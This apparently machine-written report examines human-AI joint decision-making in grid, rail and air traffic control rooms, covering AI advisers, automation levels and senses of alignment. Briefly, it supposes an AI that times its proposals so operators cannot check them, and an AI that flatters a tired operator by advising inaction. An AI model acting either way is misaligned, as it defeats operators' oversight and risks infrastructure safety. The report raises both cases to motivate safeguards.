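# Human-AI alignment in joint decision-making for safety-critical infrastructure

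## How control rooms decide, and what AI adds

Trained people run power grids, railways and airspace from control rooms, where they watch the network around the clock and step in when something threatens to go wrong. In this report, *operators* include grid operators, train dispatchers and air traffic controllers, all of whom are responsible for decisions that can leave a region without power or bring two aircraft too close together. Their employers have begun to install AI decision-support systems, which forecast trouble, warn of it or propose actions. The result is often a *joint decision*, one whose content depends on both the operator's judgement and the AI's output. Human-AI alignment in this setting concerns whether such decisions serve the ends they should. An accurate AI isn't enough to ensure this, because an operator may reject good advice or follow bad advice.

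### Three decisions

A power line heats up as the current through it rises. Its *thermal limit* is the most current it can carry without exceeding its temperature rating. If a line stays above the limit, it expands and sags until protective equipment automatically disconnects it. The power it carried then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and a large blackout can begin this way.

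Operators have to plan for failures that haven't happened. Under the *N-1 rule*, a grid of N elements (lines, transformers and so on) must stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 70. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed the other would carry 140, so the pair breaks the rule. To comply, the two lines together may carry only 100 megawatts, half their combined capacity.

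Operators relieve problems on the network by taking *remedial actions*. The cheapest is switching, in which the operator changes how lines connect inside a substation so that power takes other routes. For instance, the operator can open the coupler between two busbars (the metal bars where lines meet). If switching is not enough, the operator can use redispatch, which means paying producers to change their output. In difficult situations, the operator can also isolate part of the grid and temporarily run without the N-1 safety margin.

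*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes a case that involved nearly all of these, in a control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany. The load on one branch of the grid rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator watched it and prepared a backup plan. At 120% the alarms went off. He tried two switching plans in a simulator, but neither relieved the branch enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, so he isolated a section, which sacrificed N-1 security, and then arranged redispatch with two producers to replace this temporary fix. The cause, discovered along the way, was a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts.

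On a railway, dispatchers usually have to step in when a delay or a defect disrupts a dense timetable. If a signal failure closes one of two tracks, for example, the dispatcher must decide which train goes first over the remaining track, and can change a train's speed, route or platform. Holding a freight train for an express can leave the freight train blocking a junction that three commuter trains need. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues say the main difficulty is that local choices like this affect the rest of the network over the next hours. The dispatcher has minutes to decide after an accident, but may have a few hours when the problem is a temporary obstruction.

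An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft on converging paths must keep them a minimum distance apart, horizontally or vertically. The controller can turn one of them, change its level or slow it down, but must check that the manoeuvre doesn't send it towards a third aircraft. The geometry of a single pair is fairly simple, but watching many pairs at once is a strain. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) identify controllers' capacity to monitor traffic as the primary limit on how much traffic an airspace can hold. Supervisors manage that limit by splitting busy regions of airspace, called *sectors*, into smaller ones or merging quiet ones. Much of the AI work in this field addresses the supervisor's decision rather than the separation of individual aircraft.

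### The last time to decide

Mussi and colleagues compared scenarios from five network companies across the three domains and found that the decisions are more alike than the networks. Operators have a huge number of possible actions. On a test grid with 118 substations, for example, every generator, load, storage unit and line end can go on one of two busbars, which in theory allows up to 2<sup>532</sup> configurations. Forecasts are uncertain, and in the control room that Koster visited, new ones arrived only every one to three hours. Aims also conflict: a fuller sector of airspace moves more aircraft but tires the controller, and keeping one train on time can delay another. Operators also depend on other people. Those on the grid, for example, need producers, field crews and neighbouring control rooms to cooperate, even where the rules name one person to lead.

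Time pressure has a precise form. Every action has a lead time, the interval between starting it and its taking effect, and so there is a latest moment at which starting it still helps:

*last time to decide = deadline − lead time*

An invented case, used again later, shows how this works. At 14:00 a grid operator sees a forecast that a line will overload at 14:40. An AI proposes a switching action at a nearby substation. If switching takes 5 minutes, the operator must decide on it by 14:35. If redispatch takes 30 minutes, because someone has to reach the producers and wait for answers, the operator must decide on it by 14:10. Starting up a power station that needs two hours would have required a decision by 12:40, so that option is no longer available. Real lead times also vary in this way. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) notes that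 switching is quick, while starting production can take a few hours.

To keep redispatch as a fallback, the operator has to decide on the AI's proposal within the first ten of the 35 minutes available. If the switching action proves inadequate after 14:10, only cruder measures remain, such as isolating part of the grid. If checking the proposal in a simulator takes six minutes, the check has to begin by 14:04. Ordering redispatch immediately would be safer but may waste money on an overload that never comes, since the forecast could well improve by 14:20.

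### How developers build an AI adviser

One way to build a program that proposes switching actions is *supervised learning* from past decisions, also called imitation learning. Developers collect many examples of a grid situation paired with the action someone took. The model assigns a probability to every available action, and training adjusts it until the recorded actions receive high probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) applies this method to grid switching. The resulting model is fast, but it reproduces the habits in the record, which contains few examples of rare emergencies. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, notes more generally that machine learning predictions can become less accurate when the network changes or when new data differ from the training data.

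*Reinforcement learning* replaces the record with a simulator. The program tries actions, the simulator computes what follows, and a *reward function* turns the outcome into a number. Training favours choices that lead to a high total over time. A toy reward for each five-minute step might be

*reward = −10 × (percentage points above the limit) − 1 × (number of switching actions)*

Suppose the line in the example would run at 108% for six steps. Doing nothing then scores −480, and one switching action that clears the overload at once scores −1, so the program learns to switch. But switching can endanger people working nearby, which is why TenneT's operators coordinate it with staff on site. The formula doesn't include whether a maintenance crew is in the substation or how many minutes an operator needs to understand the proposal, so training on this reward doesn't teach the program to account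 for either.

Real systems are more elaborate. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts a method known for playing chess and Go. When the grid leaves its safe state, the program searches a tree of possible switching actions, guided by its training, and checks candidates against the N-1 rule. It then presents a set of candidates to the operator, who decides. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adds redispatch to the same kind of program. The program uses either switching or redispatch, whichever lowers the heaviest line load more, and combines them if neither relieves the congestion alone. The operator can set a preference for one type of action.

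The newest kind of adviser is the *language-model agent*, a model trained on text, like those behind chatbots, with access to tools such as databases and grid simulators. It can take a question in ordinary language, call a tool, read the result and carry on. Its characteristic fault is giving fluent but false answers. One response is to narrow what it can do. The *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on aLLarMa, an assistant for grid alarms that translates an operator's question into one of a set of database queries that people have already validated. This restriction keeps invented data fields extremely rare. It also limits aLLarMa to helping operators find out what is going on, a smaller job than proposing what to do.

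### Three modes of working

Control rooms can use a good proposal in very different ways. Much of the European work on this question comes from AI4REALNET, a research project running from October 2023 to March 2027 (AI4REALNET, *AI for Real-World Network Operation*). It brings universities together with grid, rail and air traffic companies. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project aims to develop trustworthy decision-making methods for these networks and to give researchers open simulators for validating them: Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for aircraft. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three modes in the project's framework.

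In **AI-assisted human control**, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest good options, but the operator carries out every action. The proposal that appears on the screen at 14:00 takes effect only if the operator implements it.

In **joint human-AI decision-making**, the operator and the AI can both observe, decide and act, and they exchange information so that each can see what the other is doing. The operator might tell the AI that there is a crew in the substation, and the AI would search again with that constraint. They may also learn from each other's behaviour over time.

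In **full AI-based control**, the AI performs whole tasks by itself, and the operator decides which tasks it takes on. It would switch the line and then report that it had done so. If something fails, the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation, where a person can intervene in detail.

The boundaries are softer than the labels suggest. Leyli-abadi and colleagues' account of joint decision-making also covers an AI that merely issues advice for the operator to accept, reject or modify, which is hard to tell apart from AI-assisted control. And an operator who alone presses the button can still make a joint decision in the sense defined above, because the AI's output shaped the choice. The framework's authors don't treat the modes as a ladder every control room should climb, either; they expect the right mode to vary with the situation. (The European aviation regulator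 has its own levels of AI, which return in the discussion of what alignment means.)

### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based tools to reach the control room of a transmission grid, and the best documented. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where cheap land has attracted solar parks faster than the lines can accommodate them. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows will stay within limits. GridOptions gives them *strategies* for that day, which are schedules of the substation configuration to use at each time step. It proposes only switching, not redispatch.

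The method weighs five objectives. Two concern security: low flows with everything in service, and low flows after the loss of any one element. The remaining three concern how complicated a plan is, counted in moments at which someone must switch, couplers left open, and changes from one configuration to the next. To find strategies, the software first runs a fast, simplified calculation of power flows for every permitted configuration and keeps those that remain safe for long stretches of the day. It then treats the day as a path from one configuration to another. Each step has a cost, a weighted sum of the objectives:

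*cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅*

For a given set of weights, a standard algorithm finds the best path. The software draws many sets of weights at random, which produces many plans, each the best under some set of priorities. It groups similar plans, keeps about 20 to 30 that differ in substations and timing, and tests these in the full simulator that TenneT already uses. None of this is machine learning. The developers mention learning algorithms only as a way to speed up later versions.

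The first version operators received was even more modest. The full calculation was slow, and operators have to understand a plan thoroughly before they apply it, so a new set every evening would have been too much to absorb. TenneT therefore deployed a tool that tests the same shortlist of known strategies against each day's forecast. The developers revise the list with the operators perhaps once a month. This approach can miss plans that the full search would find, but it seems sensible in a control room because operators already understand the plans it offers.

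Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's proposals improve on those operators usually consider. These results concern plans and power flows, and don't show how much better operators decide with the tool than without it.

GridOptions shows several plans partly because no set of weights suits every day and the operator may know something that wasn't available when the computation ran. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also invoke a psychological argument when they describe GridOptions as an application of *evaluative AI*, a term Miller (2023) introduced in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Most advisory software gives one recommendation and a justification for it. Miller objects that people either ignore such advice or fixate on it, and that explanations do little to help because people often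 don't engage with them. Evaluative AI offers evidence for and against each option, including options the person thought of, and need not recommend any.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses decided more accurately, and relied less on the AI, than people who received recommendations. Those who saw the evidence also rejected correct advice slightly more often. The approach also takes more mental effort, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out, and some people will prefer the easy recommendation. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent, consequential decisions where someone has time to explore. An evening review of the next day's grid fits that description well, but responding to a line that will overload in 40 minutes fits it much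 less well, particularly if the operator has only ten of those minutes free.

GridOptions also realises only half of the idea. Operators can compare the tool's plans hour by hour in tables, but they can't yet enter a plan of their own and see how it compares. Miller cares most about this ability, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues list as a future improvement. The tool works only in AI-assisted human control. In October 2025 Koster still described it as being at an early stage of development, and Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster call its help one-way in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*. It would probably have been of little use in the 120% overload that Koster watched, because it plans from the forecast and can't prepare for a surplus the forecast doesn't contain.

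### In use and on trial at the end of 2026

Other grid companies are in a similar position or further behind. NESO's review found switching-advice tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million, but most remained in test environments or gave the control room limited support. One obstacle is that no operator would carry out many of the plans that look excellent on a computer. To address this, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed configurations to operators, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the software.

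AI has gone further on narrow tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues report that an AI controller in Japan's Nagano region recommends voltage settings during live operation, and that the grid now needs far fewer switching operations to keep voltages in range. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has automated the activation of control energy, the reserve power that evens out differences between production and consumption. Its "Optimizer Autopilot" is the live case closest to full AI control, though the control-room team was sceptical of the first prototype. Both tasks recur constantly and have a measurable target, unlike most congestion problems.

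The American projects are newer. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced funding for a Siemens Energy project that will rank switching options by risk, technical constraints and operator preferences. POWER magazine describes it as a first-phase effort that should produce a prototype, with operators reviewing each recommendation before anyone acts on it. AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools in the laboratory's research control centre, including systems that combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics to reduce false answers. In Britain, NESO's *Volta programme* (2025) planned for AI tools to run alongside the control room, without directing it, in the second half of 2026, though such plans can be delayed.

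Railways have had computer support for longer, though less of it learns from data. Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, and Germany's Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, traditional traffic management relies mainly on mathematical optimisation, and the newer approach, which uses many reinforcement-learning agents to coordinate trains, is still limited to simulators such as Flatland.

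Air traffic control has the least AI in live use. Mussi and colleagues found that supervisors split and merge sectors using information scattered across several platforms, with no integrated decision-support system. By September 2025, AI4REALNET had developed a method that searches for better sector layouts with a person guiding it. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

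## What alignment between an operator and an AI can mean

Whether a decision was joint depends on what the operator would have done if the AI had proposed something else. In the running example, the AI proposes at 14:00 to relieve the line by switching at a nearby substation, and the operator agrees. If the operator would have rejected a bad plan, the decision was joint, even if this operator accepts every proposal in practice because they have all been good. The AI in effect made the decision if the operator would have accepted a bad plan as well. An operator who had settled on redispatch before looking at the screen decided alone.

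This test doesn't depend on who carries out the action, but regulators care about that a great deal. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses it to define the levels of AI in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). At Level 1, the AI informs or advises, and the user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the AI may also select and carry out actions, but the user oversees it fully and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, and the user monitors it remotely or not at all. GridOptions would be Level 1 if it were an aviation system, although the decisions it supports can be joint.

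EASA divides Level 2 again, by goals. In *cooperation* (Level 2A), the AI "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". In *collaboration* (Level 2B), the two "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". In practice, designers of a cooperating system fix in advance who does which task, and the system mainly has to report what it has done. Collaborators reassign tasks as the situation changes, so they need to communicate and share an understanding of what is happening. In EASA's example, a pilot and an AI manage a descent together. The AI controls the speed, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. They can hand tasks to each other, but only one of them is responsible for a given task at any time.

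It is harder to say what makes a goal shared. A grid operator wants to keep the line within its limits because that is the job, and developers set the AI's target with the same job in mind. One could call this the operator's own goal or a shared one. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found that "human-AI team" referred to five quite different kinds of team. They ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and at what level of detail. An operator and an AI may both aim to keep the region supplied but differ over whether a cheaper plan justifies more switching.

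Hughes and Habli's classification of how team members depend on each other is easier to apply. In *sequential* interdependence, one acts after the other, as when the AI proposes and the operator decides. In *reciprocal* interdependence, they go back and forth: the operator mentions a maintenance crew, the AI searches again, and the operator reviews the new plan. Both can produce a joint decision, but only reciprocal interdependence looks much like what EASA calls collaboration.

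### Whether an AI can take part in a shared activity

Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other constantly, yet they aren't walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains the difference through people's plans. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston. On Bratman's account:

- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out locking the other in the trunk of a car;
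- each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way;
- each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal;
- all of this is largely out in the open between them.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how teams work. They say participants in a joint activity must enter a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to work together. They must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and must maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The Compact commits participants to put the team's goals before their own short-term ones, repair misunderstandings and give warning before they drop out. Maintaining common ground takes effort. When a critical event appeared on a large shared display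 during an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, the brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the display couldn't show who had looked.

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, that current AI systems don't form shared intentions, make commitments or have common knowledge, and that they create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation then existing or on the horizon could fully enter the Basic Compact. AI agents can now hold a plan over many steps and revise it, but it is debatable whether that amounts to having intentions.

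The conclusion that an AI can't take part still doesn't quite follow. Yao presents an earlier version of Bratman's conditions as necessary for two agents to act jointly. In the 2022 paper, Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient. He allows that other mechanisms might serve the same functions, which include coordinating what the parties do, making their plans fit together and giving them a framework for bargaining and deliberation. So it makes sense to go through the conditions and look for something else that could serve the function of each intention.

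When the operator and the AI both intend the joint activity, they have a common standard of success. The toy reward from the previous section doesn't provide one because it leaves out the operator. Developers could instead use a team objective, which scores what the operator and the AI achieve together. A team objective isn't an intention, but it would push the AI's proposals in much the same direction.

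**Acting through the other's intention.** Something like Bratman's car trunk case could happen in a control room. An AI that developers reward for getting its proposals accepted could learn to show them at 14:34, one minute before the deadline for deciding on switching. By then the operator can't run the six-minute check and can no longer choose redispatch instead, so the operator's agreement means very little. A design rule can address this by requiring proposals to arrive while the operator still has time to check and refuse them.

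Software is best at fitting plans together. The program can search again when the operator mentions a crew, and if the operator wants to keep redispatch available until 14:10, it can drop plans that would take too long to check.

Alignment can mean that the operator and the AI each keep working on the joint task as long as the other does, and say so when they can't. A human colleague who lost the data feed at 14:03 would tell the operator, but an AI not designed to do this might leave its 14:00 proposal on the screen as if it were current. Developers can make the program withdraw the proposal and raise an alert, but this is harder when the failure is gradual. Klein and colleagues describe autopilots that compensate for ice on a wing without showing the crew any sign of trouble until they near the limit of what they can correct. The crew may then take over too late and unprepared. The usual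 remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say such an alarm will typically sound too early or too late.

**Being out in the open.** The operator needs access to the AI's plans and limits, and the AI needs some way to receive the operator's. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduces the requirements for automation to *observability*, which means users can see what it is doing and will do next, and *directability*, which means they can redirect it easily when they need to. Both describe only what the person needs from the machine. This suits a control room, where the operator is in charge, better than Bratman's example, in which neither traveller to Boston is in charge.

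Other papers have proposed weaker conditions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) treats common ground, predictability and directability as attributes that any partner might have, human or artificial. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) goes further and defines cooperation as actions that support joint or collective outcomes, without implying that people and machines have similar motives. Taken alone, this definition is too broad, because it would include a thermostat, which supports a collective outcome and has a dial that anyone can read and turn.

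For a control room, a reasonable middle position is to define alignment by the AI's output, without requiring the AI to have intentions. The output must support the outcome the operator is responsible for and change when the operator supplies new facts or priorities. It must also arrive early enough for the operator to reject it, with enough information about the AI's state for the operator to tell when the AI is failing.

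The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that partners in a shared activity are entitled to hold each other accountable for doing their part. Bratman (2008) disagrees that such obligations are essential, because members of a string quartet who all insist that they owe each other nothing can still play together. If Gilbert is right, an AI that can't owe anybody anything isn't a partner. In practice, EASA leaves the user accountable at Levels 1 and 2, so the operator answers for the decision on either theory.

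Some critics would also drop words such as "team" and "collaboration". Evans, Robbins and Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that "collaboration" assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and false ones. Yao's more practical worry is that people who believe they have a competent partner delegate more and check less. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "team", but they matter less for design, since an engineer who sees the AI as only a tool still has to get its proposals to the operator on time.

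### Four senses of the word

The term "alignment" is no clearer than "team". *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, 79% of which neither defined nor described values. In control rooms, "alignment" can refer to at least four things.

*Goal alignment* means that the AI's advice ranks the available actions by how well they serve the goals of the operator's job, given the information the AI has. Those goals, such as secure supply and safe crews, may differ from what the operator personally wants. Advice can be goal-aligned and still be wrong if the AI's information is wrong.

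*Conformance* is how closely the AI's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. Imitation learning aims for it directly. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns against naively making AI imitate observed human behavior, because this can build biases into the model. One alternative it offers is to prescribe how the AI should behave.

*Human-aligned confidence* concerns the percentages an AI attaches to its advice. Write *h* for the operator's own confidence that a proposal is right, *b* for the AI's confidence, and *P(h, b)* for how often proposals with that combination turn out to be right. The AI's confidence is human-aligned if

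*P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′*

If the operator or the AI is more confident in one proposal than in another, and neither is less confident in it, that proposal should be at least as likely to be right. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this. In the following invented record of 200 proposals, "right" means that the proposal would have cleared the overload safely.

| AI's confidence | Right when operator was sure | Right when operator had doubts | Right overall |
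|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 75 | 8 of 25 | 80 of 100 |
| 60% | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its 80% proposals and 60% of its 60% proposals were right. But an operator who doubts a proposal should trust the AI less when its rating is 80% than when it is 60%, because the doubted proposals were right 32% of the time (8 of 25) at 80% and 50% of the time (25 of 50) at 60%. This could happen if the AI gives its highest ratings to switching at large, flexible substations, where maintenance crews also work most often, and the operators' doubts come from knowing about the crews. The discussion of confidence includes a theorem on when this kind of advice can help.

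*Mutual understanding* means that the operator and the AI both have a correct picture of the facts that would change the decision, and that each has a good enough picture of the other to anticipate what it will do. The operator therefore needs a mental model of the AI that includes where it fails. An AI's "picture" is only stored information. EASA similarly notes that AI systems have "situation representation" and not situation awareness.

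### Six versions of one afternoon

An operator and an AI can easily be aligned in one of these senses but not in another. The table below applies the four senses to six versions of the running example. The entries are simplified to yes or no, although each sense can hold to a degree. Human-aligned confidence can be established only from a long record, not a single afternoon, so each version assumes such a record.

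| Version | Goal alignment | Conformance | Human-aligned confidence | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree and both are wrong | yes | yes | no | no |
| The AI is right by a strange method | yes | no | yes | no |
| The AI lacks a fact | yes | no | no | no |
| The operator is tired and the AI goes along | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The operator is tired and the AI doesn't go along | yes | no | yes | yes |
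| The operator knows the percentages mislead | yes | yes | no | yes |

**The operator and the AI agree, and both are wrong.** A plant that declared zero output is producing power, as in the overload at TenneT. The AI proposes switching at the nearby substation, and the operator would have done the same. The plan is good enough for the forecast load but not for the real one. The operator and the AI share a false picture of the situation, so neither understands it. Their agreement isn't much evidence for the plan, because both relied on the same forecast. If forecasts also look most settled on clear afternoons, when small solar producers feed in the most undeclared power, then the operator and the AI are most confident when they are most often wrong.

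**The AI is right by a strange method.** It proposes reconnecting lines at a substation 40 kilometres away, where this operator would never have looked. The simulator confirms that the plan relieves the line and complies with the N-1 rule. Insisting on conformance would throw away a good plan. But there is a real cost to the operator's not seeing why it works. If a new forecast arrives at 14:20, the operator won't know whether the plan still holds without running the check again. (Whether an AI should solve problems as operators do is partly an experimental question, which has a section of its own.)

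**The AI lacks a fact.** Nobody has entered in the AI's data that a crew is working in the nearby substation. Its target includes crew safety, so it ranks the options correctly given its data but still recommends a dangerous switching action. An AI trained on the toy reward, which ignores crews, could recommend the same switching action even with the crew in its data, and then goal alignment would fail too. The operator would see the same recommendation in both cases, but the first failure calls for a better way to give the AI facts, while the second calls for a different target.

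**The operator is tired.** In this version, the rules permit only redispatch to deal with the overload. Redispatch means phoning several producers at the end of a long shift, and the operator would rather wait and hope that the forecast improves. One AI, trained on this operator's past choices, recommends waiting. It has the facts right and predicts the operator very well, and the operator knows exactly what sort of advice it gives. It lacks only goal alignment. Another AI, with the same facts, recommends redispatch, which serves the goals of the job but doesn't conform to what the operator would choose.

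Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, list six things an AI might align with. In this case, the operator's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they prefer) all favour waiting. Their informed desires, meaning what they would want if they were rational and informed, may favour redispatch. Their interest is probably in going home to rest. Shen and colleagues choose the sixth, values, defined as what people morally ought to do according to individuals or society. Values come closest to the duties of a job, but none of the six matches those duties exactly. A thoughtful colleague would suggest redispatch and offer to make some of the calls, and an AI could at least suggest asking someone. If the operator still refuses, the remaining question is who has the authority to decide.

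This case also complicates an argument from Hegemann and colleagues. They rightly point out that people can trust an AI, team up with it effectively and share its model of the task while it pursues outcomes they wouldn't endorse. They therefore developed a questionnaire on whether an AI seems to understand and act on what matters to its user, and tested it on 607 people and then on another 259. But the tired operator would endorse the advice to wait, at least at that moment, and might well give the AI a high score. The questionnaire measures perceived alignment with the user's values, as Hegemann and colleagues say, and in a control room that can differ from alignment with what the job requires.

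**The operator knows the AI's percentages are misleading.** Experienced operators have noticed that when they have doubts themselves, a plan the AI rates at 80% confidence deserves less trust than one it rates at 60%, and they adjust for this. They understand the AI well, and in this case they would have chosen the same plan, but the AI's confidence is still not human-aligned.

For any two columns of the table, in either order, at least one version has a "yes" in the first and a "no" in the second. So none of the four senses implies any other, and anyone who reports that an AI is "aligned" with operators has to specify which sense they tested. In practice, alignment in one sense may still make alignment in another more likely. For example, an operator who understands that the AI has no data on crews is more likely to mention the crew.

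### Whether people should align with the AI too

Shen and colleagues think that alignment should include people adapting to AI. After reviewing more than 400 papers, they define *bidirectional alignment* as two connected processes. The first, aligning AI to humans, uses what people specify to train, steer and customise the AI. The second, aligning humans to AI, helps people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it.

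They argue mainly that people's preferences and objectives change as they use a technology, so an AI that developers fit to those preferences once will gradually stop matching them. People can also catch risky behaviour that testing missed, but only if they understand the system well enough to recognise it. There is some evidence that people's standards change. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites work on *criteria drift*, in which users revise how they judge a model's outputs as they see more of them.

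This could be good or bad for an operator. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) recalls that experts first took some moves by the Go program AlphaGo for errors and later came to admire them. Similarly, an operator who has seen thirty good plans involving distant substations may stop finding them strange and start to see why they work. But an operator may also stop worrying about the N-1 rule after seeing thirty recommendations to wait.

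Li and Song also tried to test mutual adaptation directly. In their task, an AI had to cross a small map with obstacles while seeing only the squares around it, and a partner who saw the whole map sent it short messages. When both could adapt, they reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could. The "human" partner was a program with human-like errors built in. The one-way version also lacked several other components, including an instructor that gave guidance, so mutual adaptation may not explain the whole gain. The experiment shows that mutual adaptation can work in a simulation, but not whether it would help a grid operator.

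One objection to counting an operator's adaptation to the AI as alignment is that it lets developers pass their work on to operators and describe that as progress. Repairing the misleading percentages, for example, might take months. The developers could instead send a memo telling operators to distrust the AI's 80% whenever they have doubts. The memo takes the developers almost no effort, but every operator, including those hired later, has to remember it under time pressure.

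Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that agents must conform to operators' needs and not the reverse. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) draws attention to the "repair burden", meaning who has to notice and correct misalignment. Aviation rules could make this burden fall much more heavily on people. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval and excludes those that keep learning in use. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means that people must do any day-to-day adapting between approved versions. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3.

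Freezing the model can help the operator. Klein and colleagues note that the more a system adapts to its operator's style, the harder it may be to predict, and the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in turn. If the operator and the system keep adjusting to each other, both can end up confused.

Defenders of the bidirectional view can argue that adapting to an AI doesn't mean deferring to it. Shen and colleagues include critique in their definition. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) describes aligning humans to AI as helping people see how the system's data, concepts and perspective differ from their own, and when a difference calls for trust, scepticism or intervention. On this view, open disagreement between operator and AI can be productive, and the danger is a breakdown that nobody can see. Some adaptation is also unavoidable, since no one can use a tool well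 without learning where it fails. Even Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact commits people to spending time and energy on signalling and monitoring their partners.

This answers the charge of deference better than the charge of burden-shifting. Shen and colleagues' definition sets no limit on how much adapting a designer may ask for. Li and Song do set one, in the quantity that their training method minimises. Leaving out several terms, it is

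*loss = task loss + λ<sub>A</sub> × max(0, D<sub>A</sub> − τ<sub>A</sub>) + λ<sub>H</sub> × max(0, D<sub>H</sub> − τ<sub>H</sub>)*

Here *D<sub>A</sub>* measures how far the AI's behaviour has moved from where it started, and *D<sub>H</sub>* does the same for the simulated person. Each has an allowance, *τ*. Movement within it carries no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows at a rate set by *λ*. Nobody can measure an operator's habits this precisely, but a company could still decide in advance how many hours of training an AI may require of its operators and how many new rules they may have to remember, and count both against the system when judging whether it is worth having. TenneT did something similar informally when it chose the simpler first version of GridOptions to spare its operators a new set of plans every evening.

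## How a goal for the team differs from a goal for the AI

A company can count an operator's time against an AI system only if it scores the two together. Developers of grid agents usually don't. They use an *AI-only objective*, which scores the AI's own outputs as if it ran the grid alone. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, give a typical one for a program that sets the output of generators. Apart from some multipliers that training adjusts, the reward at each interval is

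*reward = −(w₀ × generation cost + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄)*

The four *v* terms measure how far the grid exceeds its limits on line loads, voltages, reactive power (which supports voltage) and how fast generators change their output. The weights *w* set how much each term matters. The AI then trains in a simulator to find the cheapest way to stay within the limits.

### What the score leaves out

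Other grid agents have even simpler objectives. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared six reward functions for an agent that switches lines on a test grid with 14 substations. One gives a point for every step on which the grid is still running. Another is 2 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the load on the most heavily loaded line as a share of its limit. The first worked best. With it, the agent kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a simulated four weeks.

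That is a strong result for an AI running a small grid by itself, but the score does not account for an operator. Developers often add the operator afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* takes an agent trained for fully autonomous control and puts it in a tool where the operator evaluates its suggestions and confirms one. The tool produces the suggestions in less than three seconds, but the operator takes much longer to evaluate them, and training the agent for autonomous control does not make that evaluation easier.

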